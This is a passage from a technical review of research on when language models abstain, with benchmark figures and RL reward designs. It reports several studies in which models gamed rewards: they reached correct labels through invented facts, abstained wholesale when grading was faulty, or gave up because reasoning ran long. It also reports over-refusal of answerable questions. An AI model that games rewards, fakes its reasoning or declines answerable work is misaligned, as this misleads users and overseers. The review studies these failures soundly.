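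They then rescored the models and the human participants on only the problems that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and Llama3-70B from 64.6% to 49.1%, while the human score rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. The human scores come from only 18 people who answered seven questions each, but they show no sign that people relied on the clue.

A harder kind of uncertain problem would keep the statement and remove a premise. Without the premise about barking dogs, the argument no longer proves that fertilizers contain phosphorus, since dogs might bark while relics are not artifacts. But the statement still appears in the text, and the remaining premises come close to proving it. The pairs that Bottman and Oblomkov built by changing one item in one rule are of this harder kind. Syllogisms are too, because all the terms in the possible conclusions appear in the premises, which may be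 another reason models did so badly on them.

### What a solver can reward

Logic problems suit RLVR because a program called a solver can often work out the label. The solver searches for one situation in which the premises and the statement are all true, and another in which the premises are true but the statement is false.

| Situation where the statement is true | Situation where the statement is false | Label |
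|---|---|---|
| Exists | Does not exist | True |
| Does not exist | Exists | False |
| Exists | Exists | Unknown |

If neither situation exists, the premises contradict each other and the problem is faulty.

This makes the labels very reliable. Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 JustLogic problems by going through every combination of true and false, and 99.6% of the labels were correct. The labels on Shi and colleagues' altered mathematics problems were much less reliable.

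The reward can also be simpler, because "Unknown" can be the correct answer and a right-or-wrong reward needs no separate value for abstaining. But right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing, and the best guess may be "Unknown". For example, a model that has failed to find a proof might put the chances at 40% for "Unknown" and 30% for each of the other two labels. Training could therefore reinforce the habit of treating a failed search as proof that nothing follows, at least until the model gets better at finding proofs.

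Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested answer "Uncertain" often enough for reinforcement learning to sample that answer. The PaLM 2 models would rarely have given the answer "nothing follows", even though the prompt listed it, so training would have had few such answers to reward.

### Right label, wrong reason

A reward based only on the label also reinforces lucky answers. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 ProofWriter problems that PaLM 540B had labelled correctly with chain-of-thought prompting, and found a correct proof in only 28% of them. In 48%, the model had invented a fact or a rule, often one that gave a shortcut to the right answer. This test had no "Unknown" label, and the wording of the statements contained clues. For example, most statements containing "not" were false.

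Lucky answers are an even greater risk on unknown statements, because a model that answers "Unknown" after every failed search will label all of them correctly. Suppose a fifth of the responses to an unknown problem use sound reasoning and always reach the right label. The formula that Wen and colleagues derived for the advantage of correct reasoning gives these responses an average advantage of about +1.13 if 30% of the unsound responses also answer "Unknown", but only about +0.29 if 90% do. Training therefore favours good reasoning much less in the second case.

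One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a version of GRPO in which the Z3 solver scores the intermediate deductions. This should help with proofs, but a series of valid deductions doesn't show that a statement is unknown, since a further deduction might settle it. To show that, a model could list everything that follows from the premises, as Bottman and Oblomkov required, or describe two situations in which the premises hold, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. A grader could easily check the two situations.

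*SAT-RL* (2026) describes training a model to translate problems into formulas for a solver, with part of the reward based on how closely the formulas match a reference translation. This reward is particularly useful for "Unknown", because the solver can return that label by mistake when the translation leaves out a premise. The model can also answer "idk". On a three-label test, this fourth answer would let it distinguish "I found no proof" from "no proof exists".

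Even a model that learned to use "Unknown" for the right reasons might not abstain elsewhere. In these tests the prompt lists "Unknown" as a possible answer and usually defines it, while a school problem with a missing number includes no such warning. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open how far the skill their models learned from artificial syllogisms would carry over to real situations. A direct test would be to train a model on three-label problems, then give it the premises about artists, bakers and chemists and ask only whether any artists are chemists. The model would have to point out, unprompted, that the premises don't settle the question.

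## How often models abstain before they are trained to

Published abstention rates for base models range from almost zero to about half. The PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows" to a syllogism. When its prompt offered the option to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B declined 49% of the questions it could have answered. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers measure abstention. A sound measurement needs a true base model, solvable and underdetermined versions of the same problems, prompts with and without permission to abstain, many samples per problem, and a judge that recognises abstention however the model words it.

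### Base models and their tuned versions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, tested both kinds of model on UnknownBench. Its unanswerable questions ask about invented animals, foods and medicines or rest on false premises, and each set is paired with similar answerable questions.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable questions | Abstention, answerable questions |
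|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, chat | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama-2 13B, base | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, chat | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 53.8% | 17.5% |

The base models abstained almost as often on answerable questions (second column) as on unanswerable ones (first column), so the first column alone can overstate their ability to spot unanswerable questions. Post-training made the models more likely to abstain in general, and especially on unanswerable questions. The odds of abstaining were 1.3 times as high on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones for the Mistral base model, and 5.5 times as high for the instruct version.

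Even the 7% may be too high, because Liu and colleagues counted any response that contained a keyword of apology, denial or abstention. They report close agreement with human judgement, but *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) notes that such counts slightly overstate abstention, since a word like "can't" also appears in song titles and ordinary questions. If most of the base models' matches were false matches like these, their true abstention rates could be well below 1%, and we couldn't tell from the table whether the models abstain more on one kind of question than the other.

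### What else moves the number

The same reply can count as abstention under a loose definition but not under a strict one. For example, a model might answer the sprint problem with "Assuming each sprint is 60 metres, James runs 540 metres." This could count as abstention under the judge prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), which lists "making assumptions" among the signs. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead uses exact match to detect abstentions by a model trained to write "I don't know" in a box. That works for this model but would miss a base model that wrote "you never said how long the sprints are". In Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a language-model grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of replies, compared with 84% for a grader based on fixed phrases and answer matching.

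The prompt has a larger effect. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 checkpoints from four open model families. Every checkpoint had been through at least SFT. The prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, and on average they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, changing the stated threshold from 50% to 90% moved the rate by less than one percentage point.

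All of Moon's questions have answers, and the checkpoints got 35–61% of them right when told never to abstain. The extra line permitting abstention therefore made them decline many questions they could answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) found that even a single worked example of an unanswerable question can make a model decline answerable ones. The abstention rate with permission thus shows mainly that a model can produce the words of an abstention.

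Even a prompt that doesn't give permission to abstain can affect how often a base model abstains. Base models have no chat format, so researchers have to supply one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses simple templates with "User" and "Assistant" lines, chosen to get the best output. These templates present the model as an assistant, and text about assistants may contain more abstentions than ordinary text does.

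The way researchers make a problem unanswerable matters too. In the tests of hidden states, a classifier that only counted words could recognise the questions that nobody can answer. Kamiński and colleagues also trained such a classifier on one collection of these questions and found that it scored an AUROC of 0.89–0.91 on another. In both collections, the answerable questions came from trivia sets and the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the two kinds differ in style.

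How often models abstain on mathematics problems also depends on how information is removed. One method removes everything before the final question, leaving only, for example, "How many metres does James run in a week?" Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 91% of grade-school problems altered this way. Another method removes a single premise, so the problem still looks complete. Gu and colleagues tested several leading closed and open models on underspecified questions, including problems with a premise removed, and found abstention rates of 18.6–41.4%. The models and prompts also differed, so how the problems were constructed may explain only part of the gap.

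Finally, most studies take one response per question. If a model always picks the most probable next token, as Moon's checkpoints did, it can answer a question on which it would abstain in 30% of random samples. One random sample per question gives a fair estimate of the average abstention rate over many questions, but not of the rate for each prompt, which researchers need to predict a GRPO run.

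### AbstentionBench

The largest test that includes base models is AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 candidate datasets and kept those with at least some questions on which a model should abstain, then added altered versions of three mathematics and science tests. The final 20 datasets cover six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
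- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Underdetermined problems belong to the fifth group, "underspecified context". In one question from this group, a college counsellor is advising Betty and James, and the model is asked who wants to major in science or engineering. OLMo 7B Instruct answered that it was Betty and quoted a sentence about her plans that isn't in the question.

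Each model gave one response per question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct judged each response using the question, any reference answers and a label for whether the model should abstain. A response counted as abstention if it clearly expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification, or covered several interpretations. Kirichenko and colleagues report recall (the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention), precision (the share of abstentions that were warranted) and the accuracy of answers to the other questions. They focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most of the leading models on most datasets.

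The appendix gives these averages for the Llama 3.1 models and for Tülu 3, a series that other researchers trained from the same base models, releasing a version after each training stage.

| Model | 8B: abstention | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 after preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
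| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

There are good reasons to doubt that an abstention rate of 44% holds for underdetermined problems, even though it looks like strong evidence that pretraining alone teaches models to abstain. If it does hold, RLVR would have plenty of abstentions to reinforce.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of the responses used to check it. Its reported precision and recall imply that it marked roughly 9% of definite answers as abstentions. The sample deliberately included likely errors, so the usual rate may be lower. All these responses came from GPT-4o and an instruction-tuned Llama. A base model often rambles, changes the subject or invents further questions, and nobody has shown how the judge classifies such text. The judge was given the correct label, so it may also have marked vague responses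 as abstentions when abstention was correct. The averages don't include a false abstention rate, which proved essential on UnknownBench.

The 44% also combines all six reasons to abstain. Because it has read similar sentences, a base model might write that the 2050 Olympic host hasn't been chosen, but still make up a number that a math problem leaves out.

### What each stage of training changed

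The changes between the Tülu 3 checkpoints are easier to interpret than the base rate, especially from SFT onwards, when all the models write in the style of an assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues found that SFT and preference tuning usually increased abstention, but on questions with underspecified context, abstention fell sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. The 8B average hardly changed after SFT, probably because this fall cancelled out gains elsewhere. Results for the 70B models were similar.

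Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained few questions with missing context. A model trained on thousands of questions, nearly all with full answers, may learn to answer whatever it is asked. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says that researchers still know little about how individual SFT examples change abstention. Some of the gains on other questions may come from Tülu 3's training data, which includes examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in AbstentionBench.

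The fall in abstention during SFT makes it harder to infer a base model's behaviour from that of its tuned version. If an instruction-tuned model almost never abstains on underdetermined problems before reinforcement learning, SFT may have suppressed a tendency the base model had. Reinforcement learning that restored this tendency would appear to have created a new behaviour.

RLVR then lowered average abstention again, by two points in the 8B model and one point in the 70B model. Tülu 3's RLVR stage rewarded correct answers to math problems and compliance with checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues think this clear-cut reward may have affected how the models handle uncertain questions. The drop fits the earlier argument that learning to answer solvable problems can reduce abstention on others, but one or two points between single checkpoints is weak evidence for it.

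### The 24% drop in reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger loss when they compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Average abstention fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to 43% in s1.1 32B. The average fall is 24 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as 24%, and it means the models lost about a third of their abstentions.

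Both reasoning models learned through SFT on reasoning written by another model, so this result shows what imitating long solutions can do to abstention. It is nevertheless often cited against reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, abstained on 66% of the questions, about as often as the ordinary instruction-tuned models. OpenAI hasn't released a version of o1 without that training, so nobody can tell whether its abstention rate fell.

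*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison across six model families. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench, and the other half were grade-school problems and copies of them with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. The reasoning models still did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions generally did better at abstaining. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, which is plausible, but not every pair of models isolates the effect of that training. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the Llama base model, not from the Instruct version used for comparison.

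They also report that all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. But the 83 participants had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to abstain in free text. As with the syllogisms, a forced choice may reveal an ability that doesn't show in free responses.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models abstain more. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, a higher effort setting had mixed effects. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on robot instructions paired with images, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less with more reasoning effort.

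### Frontier models in 2026

The newest commercial models differ more from one another than base and tuned models did in the older tests. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test built on four decades of satellite images, allows "insufficient evidence" as a reply to every question. Twelve of the questions lack the evidence needed to answer them, and each model tried these three times. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of these 36 runs and in none of its 459 runs on questions that required a calculation. GPT-6 Luna abstained in 33 of the 36, but also in 41% of its runs on the calculation questions. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5 of the 36.

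*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. How often most of these models abstained therefore depended little on whether a correct answer was available. The altered questions aren't underdetermined in the sense used here, because a model with enough knowledge could still work out the answer and determine that it isn't listed.

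All these models have had extensive post-training, so we can't infer from their abstention rates how models behave after pretraining alone. But the rates show that two capable models can behave in opposite ways under the same prompt.

### What base models know about their own answers

Older research examines whether base models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. About 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Moon describes two ways to measure this confidence, both introduced by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). One is to ask the model whether its own proposed answer is true and read the probability it gives to "true". The other is to train an extra component to predict, before the model answers, whether it will answer correctly. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary of the work, larger models gave better calibrated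 estimates by the first method when given the right prompt.

Kadavath and colleagues also examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning. These models seemed badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that spreads out or concentrates a model's probabilities. The models had apparently become too confident overall but kept much of their information about which answers were reliable.

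Later results mostly agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even at a billion parameters or fewer, and that instruction tuning and preference tuning could damage that calibration. Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 points higher after preference tuning than after SFT. RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward may add to the problem, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) argues.

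Calibration supports the idea that pretraining supplies some of what abstention needs, but a calibrated model can still fail to abstain. If a base model tries the sprint problem ten times with the length removed, it might give ten different numbers, including 180, 540 and 900. The spread would show that the model has no settled answer, even though it gave a number every time instead of abstaining.

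Calibration also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. The same base models that were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered directly were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first. RLVR usually has models reason first, so the good calibration seen with direct answers may be absent during training.

### Chat-style text in pretraining data

Even a true base model may have learned abstention by imitating other language models rather than from text people wrote. Recent pretraining data can include chatbot conversations copied from the web and text that developers deliberately generated with models.

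The best available evidence concerns safety refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a blog post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen a mechanism the base model already had. The post contrasts these two models with LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT. A commenter adds that the pretraining data for Qwen2 included text generated by an earlier Qwen model and "high-quality multi-task instruction data".

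Abstention could have entered base models in the same way, but nobody seems to have published a count of phrases such as "there is not enough information" in a modern pretraining dataset. Such a count would need to separate assistant replies from ordinary human uses. Among the assistant replies, it would also need to separate answers to questions with missing information from answers about facts the assistant doesn't know.

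### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have sampled true base models many times on matched solvable and underdetermined problems. Shi and colleagues report starting abstention rates for two models without general instruction tuning, but they measured them as baselines for their training runs, not to search for rare abstentions.

The experiment itself would be simple. Researchers could take a base model with published pretraining data, such as OLMo, and 100 pairs of problems that differ by one missing quantity. They would draw 10,000 responses to each version, with no top-p cutoff, under four prompts:

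- the bare problem
- the problem in a question-and-answer format
- the same format with permission to abstain
- a direct question about whether anything is missing

If a model abstains 0.03% of the time, 10,000 responses have a 95% chance of containing at least one abstention. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of definite answers, there would also be about 900 false alarms, so a second check would have to confirm that each flagged response names the missing quantity. Running the same check on responses to the complete version of the problem would show how often the model names that quantity by chance.

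The results should include the rate for each problem. Repeating the test after SFT would show whether instruction tuning creates or suppresses abstention on these problems.

The whole design needs about 8 million responses for one model, which is within the range Wu and colleagues sampled for their pass@k comparisons.

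## What reinforcement learning alone does to abstention

Several groups have run reinforcement learning without first training the model on written examples of abstention. Their results show how far a reward alone can raise or lower abstention. They also give indirect evidence about whether the starting models could already abstain, but nobody has yet searched base models for rare abstentions on matched problems.

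### Rewards that ignore abstention

Shi and colleagues measured what ordinary RLVR does to abstention. They built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. For each problem, o3-mini chose one of five changes, or left the problem alone if none suited it:

- delete an essential fact
- make an essential fact vague, for example by replacing the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers"
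- add a condition that conflicts with reality
- ask about something the problem never mentions
- delete the question

Deleting a fact or making it vague leaves a problem underdetermined. The other changes make the problem contradictory or leave nothing clear to solve, so an abstention rate on SUM measures more than how often a model abstains when information is missing.

In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that fact, the numbers could also run from 18 to 52 with 21 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

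Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on solvable problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on 246 SUM problems that people had checked, 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, and the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware.

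Before training, the models abstained on an average of 0–20% of these questions. Abstention then fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on UMWP. Nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set ended at 2% or lower. This drop is much larger than the one or two points the Tülu 3 models lost during RLVR.

The training problems all had answers, but every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Training discouraged that reply on these problems and evidently made the model less likely to give it on unanswerable ones too, as the earlier argument about shared parameters predicts.

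Part of the fall could be a change in wording, because the researchers counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box. A model that wrote "there are infinitely many solutions" would have scored zero.

*TruthRL* found that right-or-wrong rewards had the same effect on factual questions. Two instruction-tuned models abstained on 8–21% of questions from the CRAG test before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

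### Mixing unanswerable problems into training

Shi and colleagues then replaced some of the solvable training problems with SUM problems and rewarded the models for abstaining on those. None of the models had SFT on abstention first. The table compares abstention after training on solvable problems alone and after training on a mix that was 10% unanswerable.

| Starting model | SUM: solvable only → 10% mix | UMWP: solvable only → 10% mix | SelfAware: solvable only → 10% mix |
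|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |

Reinforcement learning alone can make abstention common, even in a base model. The two instruction-tuned models often reached their final level within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100–150.

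These figures don't include a false abstention rate, but accuracy on solvable problems puts an upper limit on it. After training on the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of GSM8K problems correctly, so it abstained on at most 12% of them. It abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP. The two sets are not matched pairs, but a gap that large means the model distinguished the two kinds of problem to some extent.

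On hard problems, accuracy puts a much weaker limit on how often the model could have abstained. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 23% of a set of olympiad problems, down from 25%, so it could have abstained on as many as 77%. Shi's reward does nothing to prevent such abstention, because an abstention and a wrong answer on a solvable problem both earn 0. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it fails to find a solution would score as well as one that recognises missing information.

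### The small model that needed more examples

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing from the 10% mix. With the 30% mix, its average abstention rate across the three test sets rose to about 90%, so its rate on SUM must have been at least about 70%, compared with 1% for the 10% mix.

The reward offers a possible explanation. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable and the model solves a share s of the others. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, always answering earns (1 − u)s on average and always abstaining earns u. Abstaining therefore pays better when

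s < u/(1 − u).

| Unanswerable share of training problems | Always abstaining beats always answering if the model solves fewer than | Average abstention, Qwen2.5-7B | Average abstention, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of solvable problems | below 20% | about 15% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% | about 15% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from the researchers' description of their training curves. That description doesn't always match their results table. For example, it gives 20–25% for Llama after training on solvable problems alone, while the table shows 1% or less.

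Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably solved more than 11% of its solvable training problems, since it averaged almost 50% on the test sets. If it couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones at first, the 10% mix would have pushed it towards answering everything. The 30% mix could have pushed it towards abstaining, and with many more abstentions to learn from, it could then have learned which ones earned rewards. No one has tested this explanation, but it fits the final result. At the 30% mix, the model's accuracy on solvable problems was still about 49%, so it hadn't learned to abstain on everything.

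Qwen2.5-7B's abstention is harder to explain as a general shift towards abstaining. The model almost certainly solved more than 11% of its solvable training problems too, yet it learned to abstain when trained on the 10% mix. It must have started with some ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, or gained that ability early in training.

### Where the first abstentions came from

Shi and colleagues made abstentions easy to sample by including the exact phrase that earned the reward in every prompt, so a model had only to copy it. The abstention rates before training, which averaged up to 20%, also came from prompts containing the phrase. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could teach abstention to a model that had never been given the phrase, or whether the trained models would still abstain without it in the prompt.

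Offering models the option to abstain doesn't always get them to use it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,273 medical questions. They listed "I don't know" as an option and in some prompts announced a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of the models chose "I don't know", although they were wrong on 6–36% of the questions. On harder graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% of the time with a 100-point penalty.

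Training with PPO may also have helped Shi's models. PPO compares each response with a separate estimate of the expected reward, so unlike GRPO, it doesn't need a group that contains both abstentions and answers.

### A ternary reward on factual questions

The ternary reward in *TruthRL* gives 0 for abstaining, whether or not the question is answerable. The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on CRAG with GRPO, with and without retrieved documents. The abstention rates below are 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

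| Starting model | Retrieved documents | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 15.4% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 7.7% | 0.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 21.3% | 0.2% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 12.6% | 1.0% | 32.3% |

Much of this abstention was well placed. With retrieved documents, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% while its share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time. The results were less favourable without documents, where Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

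There is good evidence that Llama could already do part of this. Before training it, the researchers sampled several responses to each question and kept the most common one. Accuracy and abstention both rose with the number of samples. Voting can increase abstention only if "I don't know" is already the most common response to some questions, perhaps because the model's wrong answers differ from one another. The ternary reward may have taught Llama to do in a single response what it could already do by voting over many.

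Raising the reward for abstaining also made the trained Llama abstain more often. It abstained on 15% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 24% when it was 0 and 34% when it was 0.5. The formula from the opening section predicts an increase, but Zhang and colleagues saw almost no change when they varied the same reward.

A further run shows that a reward can produce abstention without judgement. The researchers normally used a language model to decide whether answers were correct. When they switched to a simple rule-based check, Llama ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and answering none correctly. Such a check can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If it marks nearly every answer wrong, the model gets more reward by abstaining, whatever it knows.

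The researchers also tried labelling questions in advance by sampling 256 responses to each and marking it as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. They then gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on the marked questions. This did slightly worse than the plain ternary reward. They blame the fixed labels, which go out of date as the model learns. Labels on underdetermined problems would stay correct throughout training.

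### Learning to give up on logic puzzles

In a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50% for λ = 1 and above 91% for λ = 10.

Qwen3-1.7B, a post-trained reasoning model, was trained on 80,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle had five to seven inhabitants, and the model had to work out which were knights. Every puzzle had a solution, so missing information could not explain any abstention.

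With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong on about 15% of puzzles. With a penalty of λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones. Its wrong answers fell to about 3% overall, and its correct answers fell from about 84% to 77.5%. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. The paper's results are not entirely consistent, since according to one caption the model almost never abstained at penalties up to 5, but all the detailed results show more abstention on harder puzzles.

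In the run with λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only about 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. It first became more willing to abstain in general and then learned not to abstain on easy puzzles. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have gone through the same two stages on the 30% mix.

The models' stated reasons suggest that they often abstained because their reasoning was getting long. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions. In 59%, the model cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". In 23% it said that the puzzle was too hard, and it had reached a logical dead end in only 14%. The training conditions encouraged this. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and before training about 90% of responses to hard puzzles hit that limit. An unfinished response received half the penalty for a wrong answer, while abstaining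 carried no penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues print a response from the model trained without a penalty that contains the words "I think I'm stuck here", followed by a wrong answer. This contradicts their claim that the penalty produced remarks such as "I'm stuck", which they say never appear without it. With λ = 1, the model abstained on 70% of its attempts at the same puzzle. At least in this example, the penalty changed what the model did after detecting difficulty, much as plain GRPO did in Gu and colleagues' detection experiments.

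The method also worked on competition mathematics, but with a larger loss of correct answers. Qwen3.5-4B was first trained briefly with reinforcement learning to learn the answer format. As λ rose from 0 to 10, its abstention rate increased from almost zero to 34% and its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.8%, but its correct answers fell from 88.5% to 62.9%. It lost about three correct answers for each mistake it avoided, which is worthwhile only when avoiding one mistake matters more than giving three correct answers.

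### The null result on Qwen3-14B

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) that reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. They trained Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, on 504 trivia questions with extended reasoning switched off. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention scored 0.

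The null result comes from comparing four versions of the training with one another. The researchers tested comparing responses in groups of eight instead of four, training on each question at several thresholds, and making the reward match the threshold in the prompt. Each change helped on average, but the direction of the effect varied across three repetitions and every confidence interval included zero.

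The original Qwen3-14B abstained on about 21% of TriviaQA test questions, and the four trained versions abstained on 54–73%. In the version with the best average score, wrong answers fell from 34% of all questions to 6%, while correct answers fell from 45% to 21%. So this version withheld wrong answers more readily than correct ones, but it also stopped giving more than half of its correct answers. Its average score rose from −0.141 to 0.009, barely better than always abstaining.

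The starting model did at least as well with a simple filter. The researchers took the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true, adjusted it using 500 labelled examples, and showed the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. This filter scored 0.024, and a separate component trained to judge the answers scored 0.042. The starting model therefore already had useful information about which of its answers were right, and this short run of reinforcement learning did not use it better than the filter did.

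Some of the added abstention may again be due to grading. Terven and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched a reference after minor clean-up. They later reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that this method had marked wrong. They chose the sample to include different kinds of case, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but such mistakes make answering earn less reward than it should.

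The stated threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% increased abstention by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward during training had followed the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found something similar when they trained one model on several penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by 8 points across those penalties, compared with 34 points between models trained separately. Both groups' models seem to have learned a fairly fixed level of caution rather than a rule for comparing their confidence with the stakes.

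### Rewarding shorter reasoning

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues reported that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. They trained four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. The prompt warned that information might be missing. Each response earned

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a warranted abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices a gap in its tenth sentence. If it stops after twelve sentences and abstains, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to forty sentences before abstaining, it earns about 0.63, and if it then guesses, only 0.13.

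Across the four models, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract. The average length of reasoning on these questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The researchers credit efficient reasoning in the title and abstract, but their reward also directly encouraged correct abstention. When they rewarded accuracy alone, abstention still rose significantly, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points and the reasoning became barely shorter. Adding a plain length penalty shortened the reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The efficiency term clearly made the models stop reasoning sooner, but the evidence that it made them abstain is much weaker.

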